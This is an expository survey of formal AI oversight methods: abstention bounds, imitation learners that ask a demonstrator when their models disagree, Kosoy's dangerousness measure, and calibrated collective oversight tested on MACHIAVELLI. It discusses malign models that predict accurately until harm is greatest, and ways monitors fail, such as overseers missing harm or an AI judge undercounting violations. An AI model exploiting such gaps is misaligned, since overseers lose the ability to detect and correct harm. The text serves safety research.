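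### Abstaining when there is no mentor

A company may deploy more copies of a system than people can supervise. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the agent can abstain for a reward of 0 or follow a policy it learned earlier, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy's reward is positive on a typical training input and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that input.

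Liaw and Plaut first show that careless exploration can lead to infinite expected regret. This can happen when an agent always acts in the first round and very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite.

They then show that caution can also fail. If every input lies at a distance of $T$ from the familiar one, acting once may lose $LT - 1$, and never acting may forgo a reward of $T$. No agent can therefore guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

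Between these extremes, an agent can act only in a trusted region around the familiar input and stop wherever the evidence already shows harm. For any fixed distribution of inputs, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. But the bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is mainly useful for inputs with few dimensions.

### Asking when the models disagree

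*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns to act like a demonstrator, such as a trusted person, in an environment that never resets. The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and uses Bayes' rule to update their weights whenever the demonstrator acts. It uses these weights to decide when to ask the demonstrator for help.

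1. Rank the models by posterior weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least a fraction $c$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. Draw an action with these probabilities. If they add up to less than one, use the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose one kept model assigns a 70% probability to the demonstrator approving a plan, and another assigns 90%. The imitator approves with probability 70%, rejects with probability 10% and asks with probability 20%. If the models' probabilities were 1% and 99%, it would ask 98% of the time.

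Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays among the kept ones forever with probability at least $1 - c/w$. If $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking in round $t$ and there are $|A|$ actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{c^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

so the imitator asks less and less often. They also bound the chance that the true model stays on the list and some bad event happens under the imitator. That bound shrinks toward zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. It doesn't require any limit on how bad the event is, which makes it suitable for mistakes that cannot be undone.

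The bound on how often the imitator asks is very loose. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.001 and a 99% chance of keeping the true model, it allows the imitator to ask in each of the first $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ rounds. The imitator asked far less often in a simulation where the demonstrator chose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped fitting their tastes. With about half a million models on the list, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, most of which needed no choice, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

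Cohen and colleagues say that realizability will often fail in practice, and the panel of A, B and C shows what can go wrong when it does. Suppose a trusted person gives the right answer when asked, and each model assumes that this answer matches one overseer's verdict with probability 80%. When the panel is unanimous, the models agree and the imitator never asks, even if all three overseers are wrong. When the panel splits, the imitator asks with probability 60%. With a cutoff of $c = 0.01$, it drops every other model once one overseer is four correct answers ahead, which usually happens within a few hundred questions. With only one model left, there can be no disagreement, so the imitator never asks again. Lowering the cutoff to $10^{-14}$ only raises the required lead to 24.

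### How many questions the imitator needs

Cohen's post about the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, led to a discussion of how many questions the method requires. Christiano was worried about malign models, which predict the demonstrator accurately until a wrong prediction would do the most harm. He pointed out that if many such models each go wrong at a different moment, the number of questions can grow in proportion to $1/w$. For a model as complicated as a person, $w$ could be astronomically small. Cohen agreed that this could happen in the worst case, but argued that most wrong models would fail early, so a few questions would rule out many of them.

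Kosoy proposed a rule for yes/no decisions and a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation. Suppose malign models have a total prior weight of at most $m$. The learner acts on an answer if the surviving models that predict it outweigh those that predict the other answer by more than $m$, or if no surviving model predicts the other answer. Otherwise it asks. At first, each question removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each one removes at least one model, and the learner has already discarded any model with less weight than the true model could have. The total number of questions is roughly

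$$\ln\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m}{w}.$$

With $m = 1\%$ and $w = 0.01\%$, this is about 100. The method is therefore practical if malign models don't greatly outweigh the true one. Christiano accepted the argument for this simple case, but thought there was a significant chance that the ratio $m/w$ is $2^{100}$ or more.

### Whether a best model exists

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that without realizability, there may be no model that stays near the top of the ranking. Suppose a harmless model predicts the demonstrator's opinions about flowers well, and a malign one does the same for butter. If only opinions about butter matter for a while, the harmless model may lose so much weight that the imitator drops it. The remaining models could then all be malign and agree on a harmful action, so the imitator would not ask the demonstrator.

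Cohen answered that any real system runs for a finite time. The model with the best record at the end can't have had a weight too close to zero earlier, because it would not have recovered, so a low enough cutoff would keep it throughout. Cohen added that harmless and malign models should be equally likely to contain knowledge about butter, and that a capable learner could create a new model that predicts both sets of opinions. Demski still saw no reason why a good model should always stay near the top without realizability.

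Cohen shows that a suitable cutoff exists, but the developer has to choose it in advance. Suppose A and B answer 1,000 questions and someone reveals every right answer. In about one run in twenty, the overseer that finishes ahead was at some point at least 17 correct answers behind, with less than a ten-billionth of the other's weight. Longer runs allow larger deficits, and the bound on how many times the system asks grows with the cube of $1/c$.

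Demski also doubted that the method would work for neural networks, because developers usually train one network rather than many competing ones. Training several copies would cost more, and the copies might share flaws. The reward-model experiments support this last concern, since models with the same pretraining often overrated the same answers. Cohen considered finding sufficiently different models an open research problem, not a reason to abandon the approach.

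Kosoy has raised a related problem for guarantees that assume an AI system can model its user exactly. If the system isn't capable enough to do that, the guarantee no longer applies, but the system may still be able to cause a catastrophe without being able to work out that it shouldn't.

Kosoy therefore proposes a second requirement, which should hold even when the system can't model the user. Let $S$ be some future event, such as the arrival of a better AI system. Compare two plans, both of which switch to the best policy by the user's own standards once $S$ happens. Until then, one follows a safe baseline policy and the other follows the learning system. The system's dangerousness is

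$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{baseline until } S}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{system until } S}],$$

where $U$ is the user's utility. It should be close to zero or negative for every choice of $S$. The switch matters because a system could leave the present unharmed while destroying options that people would need later.

Kosoy thinks this may be achievable, because a system can test how well it predicts the user's answers and return to the baseline when it predicts them badly. But such tests may not show how the user would respond to a rebuttal they have not yet heard.

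### Controlling the rate of harm

Calibrated Collective Oversight, which Overman and Bayati present in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also uses a safe baseline. It doesn't need a model of the user or a mentor. In each situation $s$, an AI agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. One of the options is always a cautious baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. Each overseer $i$ scores every action, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's:

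$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

The system takes the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. The table gives an invented example with three overseers.

| Action | Utility | Overseers' scores | Penalty | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user first (baseline) | 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
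| Edit one file | 8 | 5, 6, 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Delete the old files | 10 | 1, 2, 9 | 11 | 10 | −1 | −34 |

The system deletes the files when $\lambda$ is 0, edits one file when $\lambda$ is 1, and asks the user when $\lambda$ is 4. The penalty counts differences in either direction, so an action that every overseer rates far above the baseline also gets a large penalty. The overseers don't have to agree on what is good, but the system may reject useful actions because they are unusual.

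After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates its caution:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the developer will accept, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.09, and a safe action lowers it by 0.01.

Let $\bar\lambda$ be the level above which the system always chooses the baseline. If $\lambda$ starts no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$, the average loss over $n$ rounds satisfies

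$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \ell_t \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

The proof adds up the updates to $\lambda$. After $n$ rounds, $\lambda$ has changed by $\eta$ times the total loss minus $\eta\alpha n$, so the average loss can stay above $\alpha$ only if $\lambda$ keeps rising. But once $\lambda$ reaches $\bar\lambda$, the system chooses the harmless baseline and $\lambda$ stops rising. In the example above, $\bar\lambda$ is 3, and if $\lambda$ starts at zero with the same $\alpha$ and $\eta$, the bound on the average loss is 41% after 100 rounds, 13.1% after 1,000 and 10.3% after 10,000.

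This guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent chooses. Unlike a regret bound, it limits the rate of harm regardless of how good the best overseer is. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the system will be useful, because a system that always chose the baseline would also satisfy it.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem needs a baseline that never causes harm. Doing nothing is often safe, but not for a system meant to warn hospital staff that a patient's heart is failing.

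The system also has to observe the loss after every action. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to $D$ rounds adds only $D/n$ to the bound, and that random errors averaging zero also matter less over time. Systematic errors persist, so if an AI judge supplies the losses and misses half of the violations, the system can appear to meet its 10% target while the true violation rate is 20%.

Finally, every action other than the baseline must have a penalty above zero. If all the overseers give a harmful action the same score as the baseline, no value of $\lambda$ will prevent it. $\lambda$ rises each time the action causes harm, until the system has given up every action that carries a penalty but still takes the harmful one.

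Overseers who barely notice the harm cause a milder version of this problem. If a harmful action has a utility advantage of 10 and a penalty of only 0.1, $\lambda$ must reach 100 to block it. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and the step size is 0.1, the bound allows 1,001 more violations than the target rate permits.

### Results on MACHIAVELLI

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can often gain by deceiving or harming others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action was, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers, each focused on one concern such as honesty or fairness. The loss was the number of ethical violations beyond those of the baseline, which was the action with the fewest violations in each situation. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

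| Method | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a 10% target, the violation rate was about half the rate without oversight, and the reward was 9% lower. Rewards varied considerably between runs, so the results don't show that a 15% target increases reward. The violation rates were close to their targets, much closer than the theorem guarantees after only 100 steps.

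The experiment made two of the theorem's assumptions easy to meet. The baseline had zero loss by definition, and the system learned the loss after every step. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, so the rates would omit any the model missed.

Overman and Bayati warn that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. For these, they recommend also monitoring individual actions. A very low target would not solve this. In the example with $\bar\lambda = 3$, the bound allows up to 31 violations beyond those permitted by the target rate, even if the target is one in a million. Starting $\lambda$ at 3 removes 30 of these, but the system then only asks the user until $\lambda$ has fallen. With any target above zero, $\lambda$ keeps falling after every safe action until a violation raises it again.
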